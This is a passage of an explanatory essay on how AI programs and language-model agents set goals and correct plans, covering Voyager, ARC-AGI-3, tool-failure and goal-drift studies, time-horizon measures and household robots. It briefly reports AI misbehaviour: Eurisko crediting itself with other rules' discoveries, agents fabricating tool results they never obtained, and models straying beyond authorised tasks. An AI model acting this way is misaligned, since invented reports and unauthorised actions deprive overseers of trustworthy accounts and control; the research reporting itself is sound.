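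Curiosity by itself gives a program a reward but not a goal, which in planning means a condition to bring about. Later programs generate such conditions and practise achieving them. One from 2018 generates pictures of a scene and trains a robot arm to make the camera's view match them. Another 2018 program sets itself goals that it reaches only some of the time, because it learns little from goals that are too easy or impossible. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling had already described a program that learned to reach many different goals, but people chose the goals.

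These programs cannot assess which of their goals are worthwhile. A kitchen robot could spend years learning to arrange crumbs, because each new arrangement would count as novel.

Language models can supply some of this missing judgement. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The researchers gave it only the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures, then proposes the next task. For example, if the player has a wooden pickaxe and is near stone, it may propose mining some to make a better pickaxe.

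GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, runs it and uses any error messages to correct it. A second call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. Voyager stores successful programs for reuse, and after four failed rounds it drops the task and requests another. It found 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier language-model agents. When the researchers replaced its proposed tasks with tasks in a random order, it found 93 percent fewer.

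Voyager gets its goals from GPT-4, which was trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, including what players usually do next. Nobody wrote a list of goals for it, and better perception can't explain its choices, because it reads the state of the game as text. A designer in 1999 could have built Voyager's loop but had no general source of knowledge about which goals are sensible. Having such a source is the clearest conceptual advance in goal selection since then. Its weakness is that the model might propose only what people already find worth doing, and Minecraft is among the most thoroughly documented games in the world.

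### Games that do not state the goal

A fairer test would use games that nobody has written about. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, has 135 small turn-based games. Players are told which actions are available, but not the rules or what counts as winning. The games appear as grids of coloured squares, so perception matters little.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, each with one attempt at a game. Each game was completed by at least two people, which is the basis for the claim that humans can solve all of them. A typical person can't solve them all, since people completed the game in only 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games, or 42 percent.

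Models earn points for completing levels, and lose some if they take more moves than the median person who completed the level. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. The table gives scores since then. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

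| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no score listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The gap between the two columns suggests that in the standard setup the models mainly had trouble keeping track of what they had worked out.

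In a separate setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own planning software. For a maze game with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. It wrote these rules itself, as people do for a STRIPS planner, although nobody had described the game to it.

ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities the games test, but "goal discovery" would be more accurate. The designer of each game decides what counts as winning, and the player has to find out what that is. ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended goals. The player must still guess at an aim and test the guess, which no competition planner and no version of MuZero had to do.

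Some of this skill may come from practice on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. The model stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

### Research questions

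Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that choose what to study, as scientists do. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It kept a list of possible investigations and pursued the most interesting one. Before it ran out of interesting investigations, AM arrived at prime numbers and at the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians had known since the eighteenth century.

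The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI presented in 2024, uses language models to choose and pursue research ideas in machine learning. People supply a research area and a starting program. The system proposes ideas, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, searches the literature for duplicates, runs experiments and writes a paper. In 2025, a later version wrote three papers for a conference workshop, and the reviewers favoured one of them. That paper addressed a real but small research question, and reported that a method for training networks to generalise better had not worked.

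By contrast, people had posed the questions behind the famous mathematical results of 2026 long before. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports two recent results. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of a 1957 conjecture, which says that eight smaller copies of any convex body can cover it. The AI found the proof with minimal human help, but it used a formulation of the problem that a mathematician had already worked out. Claude proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI also helped to prove in 2026, dates from 1859.

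In the same article, Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences says that AI solves problems people have already posed, and that it is unknown whether it can formulate scientific problems by itself. The AI Scientist shows that AI can formulate some. It is harder to judge whether AI can formulate important ones. Counting solved conjectures won't help, because a question becomes famous only after mathematicians have struggled with it for years, so any famous problem solved in 2026 had to be one that people posed. A better test would be whether mathematicians take up questions that AI systems raise.

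According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a successor test in early 2027 that requires coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### Whose goals are they?

One objection to all of these systems is that none of their goals are really their own. To choose a goal, a system needs a criterion, such as the value of a parcel, a rule about mines, or learning progress. Either someone else supplied that criterion or the system chose it using another criterion, which must itself have been supplied or chosen. Because the system has existed for only a limited time, this chain must end in something it did not choose.

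This argument applies equally well to people. Nobody chooses to feel hunger or curiosity, and people revise their values in light of other values, which come from their upbringing or their nature. The philosopher Galen Strawson uses a very similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. If we accept that conclusion, the argument no longer distinguishes machines from people. Anyone who thinks people have goals of their own must mean something weaker by "own" than chosen without relying on any unchosen values.

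In 1971, Harry Frankfurt suggested one such meaning, that a desire is fully a person's own if the person, on reflection, wants to act on it. ARTUE and the curious robots fail this test because they can't examine their criteria. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its own rules for judging what was valuable. One rule raised its standing by adding its name to the list of rules credited with discoveries that other rules had made. Being able to revise a criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the new one will be better.

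The objection is right about where the criteria come from, but it treats all these cases as the same. They differ in how much the system must work out to get from the supplied criterion to a goal. In ARTUE's rules, people had named the goal in advance. Schmidhuber could not have listed what a robot would find interesting, and nobody told GPT-4 that stone comes after wood. Language-model agents that stray from their assigned tasks show that training can also produce aims that no designer intended.

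Separately from the question of ownership, Cox objects that the usual definition of a planning problem leaves out what is wrong with the starting state. A planner told to put block D on block A is given no reason for doing so. If D is the roof of a house, the reason is to keep the rain out. An agent given that reason can look for another cover when D is missing, or drop the goal if someone demolishes the house, whereas an agent given only the goal will keep trying to put D on A.

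Cox instead defines a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions, now or later. The agent should start from what it observes, what it expected, its background knowledge and a record of its earlier goals and plans. A solution consists of an explanation of what is wrong, a goal that would put it right, and a plan. Cox presents this as a challenge to the field, doesn't claim that MIDCA has met it, and notes that agents find it hard to tell real problems from minor surprises. Today's language models can easily explain why a house needs a roof if someone asks, but noticing that the roof is missing while doing another job, and judging whether it matters, is harder.

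## Language-model agents on long computer tasks

Programmers now give language-model agents jobs that would take a person hours or days, and such jobs rarely go as planned. A test fails for an unexpected reason, or the fault turns out to be in a different file from the one named in the bug report. These jobs are therefore the best available test of how well an agent corrects a plan while carrying it out. Perception plays little part, because almost everything the agent deals with is text.

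### One repair, step by step

Suppose the delivery robot's booking program lists deliveries booked for after 11 p.m. under the following day. A programmer asks an agent to fix this without changing the database. The agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, an ordinary program that lets the model search files, edit them and run commands. The harness sends the model the request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a command or a final message. If it is a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. The repair might go like this:

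1. The model reads the request and looks through the files.
2. It writes a task list: find the code that sets the date, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix the code, run all the tests.
3. It finds that the code uses the server's clock, which is an hour ahead of the office.
4. It writes a test that books a delivery for 11.30 p.m. The test fails, which confirms the cause.
5. It changes the code to use office time. The new test passes, but an old test of the monthly report now stops with an error, because the report compares the new dates with stored ones in server time.
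6. It adds an item to the list. Rewriting the stored dates would be easiest, but the programmer has ruled that out, so the model makes the report convert them as it reads them.
7. It runs all the tests again, and they pass.
8. It sends a final message describing the change. The message contains no command, so the harness stops.

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues popularised, under the name ReAct, a method in which an agent alternates between written reasoning and action. The agent chose subgoals to reach the goal the programmer had chosen.

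The plan is text in the record, partly in the task list and partly in the model's reasoning. Some harnesses also keep the list in a separate file, so it isn't lost when the record grows too long and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Usually nothing checks that the model follows its list.

Language-model agents also have no built-in check that forces them to revise a plan. PLANEX1 tested its kernels, the conditions the rest of the plan depended on, before every step. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that when a language-model agent's tool fails, the failure reaches the model only as more text in its history. The model revises the plan if it reads that text as a reason to. A harness can add fixed triggers, such as a rule that all tests must pass before the agent may stop, but the model still has to work out what to change.

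### Why long tasks depend on correction

Suppose a repair takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. If the agent corrects none of its errors, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

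Correction can also do harm. Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of its steps wrong, and that when it checks its work it fixes nine in ten of those errors but spoils 1 percent of the steps it had got right. The share of wrong steps is then 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09 percent, slightly more than if it had never checked.

| Steps | No correction | Fixes nine errors in ten | Fixes nine in ten, spoils 1% of correct steps |
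|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.002% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed with probability s. If it gets each step right with probability p, the answer is

H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so an improvement that looks tiny in a test of single steps makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

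Experiments since 2023 have shown that language models' errors are neither independent nor equally likely at every step, although the formula assumes they are both.

### Reviewing an answer without new information

Language models in 2023 often replaced correct answers with wrong ones when they reviewed their work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer questions, criticise their answers and then answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89 percent after a second. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent after one review. The models could not identify which of their answers were wrong, so they changed correct ones too.

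Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. The improvement is unsurprising, because the model revised only wrong answers and so could not make a right one wrong.

Models also seem less likely to correct an error in their own output than the same error from another source, a tendency that *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a "blind spot". Woo and colleagues cite an experiment that took a false claim from a model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from the user or a tool. The share of cases in which the model openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

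These results explain why agents did well at programming before they did well at most other work. When a test fails, the agent learns from an outside source that something is wrong and roughly where. The scores are now out of date, because developers have since trained models to review their own reasoning.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning, to measure execution alone. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

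Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, whether or not that total was right. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but still got worse when some were wrong.

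The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive job with practice.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, however, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a record of entirely wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, not for continuing the text plausibly. The other is that the model may have worked out each turn afresh, because the harness removed its earlier reasoning from the record.

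Other remedies had drawbacks. Telling models to check their previous total at every turn gave mixed results, because some ran out of room in the record and others made mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the last few turns helped, but it can remove instructions an agent still needs, such as a programmer's instruction to leave the database alone while repairing software.

In a further test, the models received many words at once and had to correctly add the numbers the words stood for at least 80 percent of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add at most six.

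The experiment shows that reasoning can stop errors from spreading, but not how well models repair them, because its measure of task length ignores later corrections. For evidence from more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agents in three tests and judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because it is often unclear which step was the mistake.

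### When a tool fails

An agent that gets an error message has to decide whether to retry, repair or abandon the failed action. Woo and colleagues give an example of each. If a server is temporarily unavailable, the agent should send the same request again. If an edit fails because the agent left a field empty, it should fill in the field. If a service refuses access because the agent lacks a password, it should stop and tell the user.

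Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models from 2026 on these decisions. Their test, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use simulated tools, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. The researchers made a chosen tool fail, either with an error message or silently, by returning something plausible in form but wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault either disappeared after one call or was permanent. If it was permanent, the agent had to find another route or, where there was none, give up. The table shows how often the models recovered on average:

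| | Fault disappears after one call | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent error | 28% | 18% |

The models in the table had been warned that tools might fail and told what to do about it. Without this warning, they did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when nothing went wrong, but 49 percent when a tool failed once with an error message. The warning raised the second figure to 75.5 percent, so Claude could recover from such a failure but often didn't without the warning. When the error was silent and lasted for one call, the warning raised the success rate only from 6 to 28 percent. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible number, the agent sees no failed step to react to. The underwater vehicle in the goal-reasoning experiment similarly drifted off course without detecting any discrepancy.

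Zhu and colleagues argue that recovering from faults is a distinct ability that does not automatically improve with model size. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in completing undisturbed tasks but only 5 in recovering from faults. Six models is a small sample, however, and they differ in training as well as size. The effect of the warning is better evidence that the two abilities can vary separately.

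Where an error message appears in the record also matters. Woo and colleagues tested 13 downloadable models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When an error message about a temporary fault appeared as an ordinary tool result, five of six models retried in at most 37 percent of cases. They then had the harness repeat the error in a new message, with a sentence of advice. On ToolMaze tasks with error messages, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. On another set of 24 tasks, it made no measurable difference.

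They also tried deleting the failed call from the record. Some of Meta's Llama models then often failed to stop when they could not fix the error. This is in tension with the finding by Sinha's team that removing old mistakes prevents new ones. A failed action left in the record may encourage the agent to repeat it, but it is also the agent's only evidence that the action failed. Fikes's design for Shakey avoided this conflict because the robot changed its model of the world after a failure, and the planner worked from that model rather than from a history of attempts.

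Some actions aren't safe to retry. If a payment request times out, the bank may already have made the payment, and a second request could pay the bill twice. *UndoBench* (2026) places 36 faults in business workflows, at different points relative to when the agent changes something outside itself. It is designed to measure how well agents recover from faults separately from how well they do the job when nothing goes wrong.

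An agent may also hide its failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that respond to a failed tool by reporting a specific result they never obtained. A programmer who reads that the data are unavailable can act on it, but may not notice an invented figure. Having a second language model compare the agent's claims with the tools' output reduced such inventions and increased the number of correct recoveries. The models that reviewed their own answers in 2023 had no such outside information to check against.

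### Drifting away from the goal

An agent can recover from every error and still end up pursuing the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term *goal drift* for an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. They put models in charge of a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the companies' carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to adopt it.

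The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal when left alone, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent that falls from 80 percent to 60 percent has a drift of 0.2. All four models drifted. Models told simply to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when models were also told that this was their one and only goal. With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

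Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others over the same 30 quarters. They then had each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted. Several continued the drift, even though the original instructions were still in their context. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the assigned goal in every version of the share-trading test. This looks like self-conditioning, except that the mistakes in the record were another model's bad decisions.

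Many of the models had identified the right goal. In one version, they put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Unclear wording was part of the problem. GPT-5-mini recovered completely once the instructions stated that the budget included existing shares.

Drift in this sense is not always a fault. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues gave agents the goal of putting insured patients ahead of others in an emergency room, while reports of deaths put pressure on them to treat the most seriously ill first. An agent that did so counted as drifting.

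Agents can also go beyond their assigned tasks without such pressure. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) listed trouble staying within authorised tasks among the reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as new models appear, defines it as the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The length of a task is the time a human expert takes to do it, not the time the agent takes, which is usually much less.

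To estimate a horizon, the researchers time people on a range of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

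In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months, according to a note by METR (2026) on the limits of the method. The tasks are largely in software, and individual estimates can be very uncertain. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same note is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The trend is more certain because it spans several orders of magnitude. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that capabilities were still improving rapidly, so the newest models probably have much longer horizons.

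Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. After reviewing what agents had done, they attributed its growth partly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An older version of GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1 rarely did this, although it was more inclined to give up early.

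The horizon doesn't show how much correction contributed. An agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of steps and never fixes any has an even chance of completing 693 steps. An agent that makes errors in 1 percent of steps but fixes nine in ten has the same chance, and therefore the same horizon, but it would cope far better with a job that had many unpredictable failures.

The curve of success rate against task length might show whether agents recover from mistakes. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each hour, never recovered, and completed half of four-hour tasks, it would complete only 6 percent of sixteen-hour ones, since it would have to get through four such stretches in a row. If an agent did much better than that on long tasks, recovery would be one possible explanation. But METR warns that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately,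 so its horizons for 20 and 80 percent success are not independent measurements.

Mistakes are also often easier to correct in these tasks than in ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, and none involves exchanges with a person who might change the request. A program can usually score the result, so the agent can often run a similar check itself. In ordinary work, the agent may have to find out what counts as an error.

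OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents used in the company's own research completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That would put their horizon at around three hours, shorter than METR's estimate for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is loose because the tasks and methods differ and METR's estimate is very uncertain. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

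To measure correction directly, researchers have to introduce the same fault into every agent's run, as ToolMaze does. Nobody appears to have done this yet with tasks that take a person a full day.

### Knowing when to drop a goal

The agent loop that Rao and Georgeff described in 1995 ended every round by dropping intentions that had succeeded or become impossible. A language-model agent's loop has no such step, so the agent drops a task by crossing it off a list or sending its final message. The model's training determines when it does so.

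Agents are good at recognising success when they can run a test. Without one, they rely on their own judgement, which can fail, as in the invented results described above. They are worse at recognising that a goal is impossible. In ToolMaze, they recovered from only 38 percent of permanent faults even when the fault produced an error message, though recovery included finding another route as well as giving up. The agents that solved planning problems one step at a time recognised fewer than a tenth of the impossible ones.

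The open-minded agents of the 1990s would also drop an intention if their desires changed. Menon and colleagues tested something similar by changing the goal in a model's instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit, like Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The test was somewhat unfair because the researchers edited the original instructions without announcing the change, whereas a real client would normally send a new message. Still, agents with the same loop and instructions followed different commitment rules depending on which model they used.

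The designer of a BDI agent could program a rule for when to stop pursuing a goal. With a language-model agent, the designer can state the rule in the prompt or train the model to follow it, but then has to test whether the model complies. A harness can enforce a few simple rules, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps, but it can enforce "stop when the goal has become impossible" only if some program can detect when that has happened.

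In return, designers no longer have to anticipate every kind of problem. PRS needed a procedure for each fault, and Remote Agent needed a model of the spacecraft's components. When the booking program was repaired, nobody had written a rule connecting a broken monthly report to dates stored in another time zone. The model could interpret the error because it had learned from a lot of text about programs and how they fail.

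Language models give agents a new source of knowledge for correcting plans during execution, which is a conceptual advance even though a programmer in 1999 could have written the harness. Remote Agent could diagnose a stuck thruster but not its own deadlock, because it had no model of its own code. A language-model agent can attempt to diagnose such software faults even when nobody has modelled the software for it.

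## Robots that act on spoken requests

When someone asks a robot for a drink, it has to find one with a camera and pick it up with a hand. Vision programs have improved so much since the 1990s that they could account for most of the progress in household robots, even without new ideas about goals or plans.

### Planner, sequencer and controller

Many robots of the 1990s ran three programs side by side. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, reports that at least three groups arrived at this design more or less independently. A robot built this way would handle "bring me a drink" roughly as follows:

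- The *deliberator* does slow work such as planning. A person first has to turn the request into a goal, for example that a cola can is in room 214. The deliberator then plans to go to the kitchen, pick up a can, return and hand it over.
- The *sequencer* carries out each step using procedures that people have written. The one for picking up a can might tell the robot to close its gripper, try again from the other side if the gripper closes on nothing, and ask for a new plan after two failures.
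- The *controller* connects sensors to motors and runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall or moving forward without hitting anything.

Gat explains the division by what each program stores. The controller keeps almost no record, the sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. Behaviours in the controller should "fail cognizantly", meaning they must detect any failure so that the sequencer can respond. Remote Agent had a similar structure, with its executive as the sequencer.

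In 1993, Gat's robot Alfred was the only entrant to complete a contest to deliver coffee in a maze. It had a map but not its starting position, so it followed a wall and compared the turns with the map. One person wrote all its code for the contest in three days. Better planning would not have helped either Alfred or Herbert, a robot built on Brooks's subsumption architecture, to recognise objects. Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when the pot was near. Herbert looked for soda cans by itself, but Gat knew of no record that it had ever fetched one without a fault.

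### SayCan: useful and possible

In 2022, a team at Google gave the deliberator's job to a language model. The system, SayCan, comes from Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. It controlled a wheeled robot with one arm, which had already learned short skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the can". To choose the next skill, SayCan computes a score for each one:

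score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill will succeed now)

The language model supplies the first probability, based on how well the skill's description continues the text of the request. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the second from the camera picture. Suppose the robot is standing beside the person who asked for a drink, with no can in view:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
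|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cola can | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a cola can | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Find a sponge | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

With the language model's usefulness scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a can that isn't there. Multiplying each score by the action's chance of success ranks finding a can first. SayCan then adds "find a cola can" to the text, and once the robot is in front of a can, picking it up is both useful and likely to succeed. The process repeats until "done" gets the highest score.

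Ahn and colleagues tested 101 requests and had people judge the plan separately from the result. In the practice kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84 percent of the plans were valid and the robot carried out 74 percent of the requests. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Planning was almost as good in the unfamiliar room, but the gap between valid plans and completed requests roughly doubled. On a further 21 requests that involved drawers, every plan was valid, but the robot completed only a third of them.

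Ahn and colleagues attribute 65 percent of the errors to the language model, which often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. They attribute the other 35 percent to the estimates of success, which better cameras might have improved. When they replaced the language model, PaLM, with an older one called FLAN, the share of valid plans fell from 84 to 70 percent, and the share of requests the robot carried out fell from 74 to 61 percent. Perception can't explain this difference, since the robot and its skills stayed the same, but PaLM's larger size may.

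When a person said they had just worked out and would like a drink and a snack, SayCan brought water and an apple. The person had chosen the goal only in outline, and the language model filled in the rest. A planner from 1999 could not have worked out what to bring, even with a perfect camera. Doyle and Dean had hoped in 1996 for machines that infer what their users want, and SayCan is a small example.

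### Inner Monologue: reporting failure

SayCan listed each skill as a completed step in the language model's text even if the skill had failed, for example because the can had slipped out of the gripper. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added a report to that text after each skill on whether it had succeeded, and the language model used the report to choose the next step. This applies Gat's rule about detecting failure, but the language model chooses the response, so nobody has to write the recovery procedure.

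In 120 kitchen tests, SayCan alone completed 30.8 percent of the tasks. This rose to 48.7 percent when a trained vision program reported whether each skill had succeeded, and to 60.4 percent when a person also told the language model which objects were present. In some tests, the experimenters deliberately made skills fail. SayCan alone then completed none of the tasks that combined driving and handling objects, compared with 25 percent when success reports were added and 75 percent with both kinds of information.

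Perception accounts for much of the success in these results, since the robot also needs a camera to detect a failed grasp. But the robot failed in about 40 percent of the tests even when a person did the object recognition, so a better recognition program would not have been enough. Some failures came from the arm, some from wrong success reports, and some from the language model, which occasionally ignored the reports and chose objects that weren't there.

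Inner Monologue could also change course in ways its examples had not covered. When a person changed the request halfway through and later said to finish the previous task, the robot switched both times. In another test, the robot was asked to put any two blocks in a bowl and tried to lift one that was too heavy. After a person told it why the attempt had failed, it proposed finding a lighter block. This changed its plan but not its goal, since the request allowed any two blocks, although Huang and colleagues describe it as proposing a new goal.

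### Gemini Robotics and the source of failures

SayCan could choose only from a fixed list of skills. Most current systems instead use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and produces motor commands for the next moment or so. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images from the web, then train it further on recorded robot movements.

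*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, combines such a model with an *orchestrator*, a second model that breaks the request into steps, uses camera images to judge when each step is finished, and revises the plan. The orchestrator can also search the web. If someone asked for a drink without caffeine, it could look up which cans on the shelf qualify.

The action model can correct some mistakes without the orchestrator, because it writes a short note about its next movement before making it. In one run, a humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The model then wrote a note to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

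The team tested long tasks such as packing a suitcase, sorting rubbish and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps, and scored how much of each task the robot completed. The action model alone scored at most 44 percent, while the full system often scored nearly 80 percent. The team also replaced the specialised orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and classified the failures. The table compares these with SayCan's failures, counting a SayCan run as a movement failure if the plan was valid but the robot did not complete the request.

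| System | Wrong plan | Misjudged when a step was finished | Movement failed | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, practice kitchen | 16% | not separated | 10% | 26% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 19% | not separated | 21% | 40% |
| SayCan, drawers | 0% | not separated | 67% | 67% |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, general-purpose orchestrator | 25.5% | 6% | 13% | 44.5% |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, specialised orchestrator | 9% | 4% | 9% | 22% |

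The two systems did different tasks, so their totals aren't comparable. Within Gemini Robotics 1.5, replacing the general-purpose orchestrator with the specialised one halved the failures, and almost three quarters of the improvement came from better plans. Planning therefore caused most of the failures with the general-purpose model, but with the specialised one, planning and movement failed equally often.

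Better perception may explain some of the improvement in the plans. The specialised orchestrator had extra training in judging space and progress from pictures, and a model that misreads a shelf will give the wrong instruction even if its reasoning is sound. This comparison changed both the planner and part of the robot's vision, unlike the comparison of PaLM with FLAN.

### Grasping, retrying and factory work in 2026

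DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists its success rates by task. With one type of hand, the humanoid Apollo picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3 percent of attempts and from the floor in 45.7 percent. With a more dexterous hand, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in.

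These figures show how much a robot gains from noticing its mistakes. With one attempt, Apollo gets a can from a shelf 76 percent of the time. Suppose it always notices when it has failed and may try once more. If the can stays on the shelf and the two attempts are independent, its success rate rises to 94 percent. If every failed attempt knocks the can to the floor, the rate rises to 87 percent.

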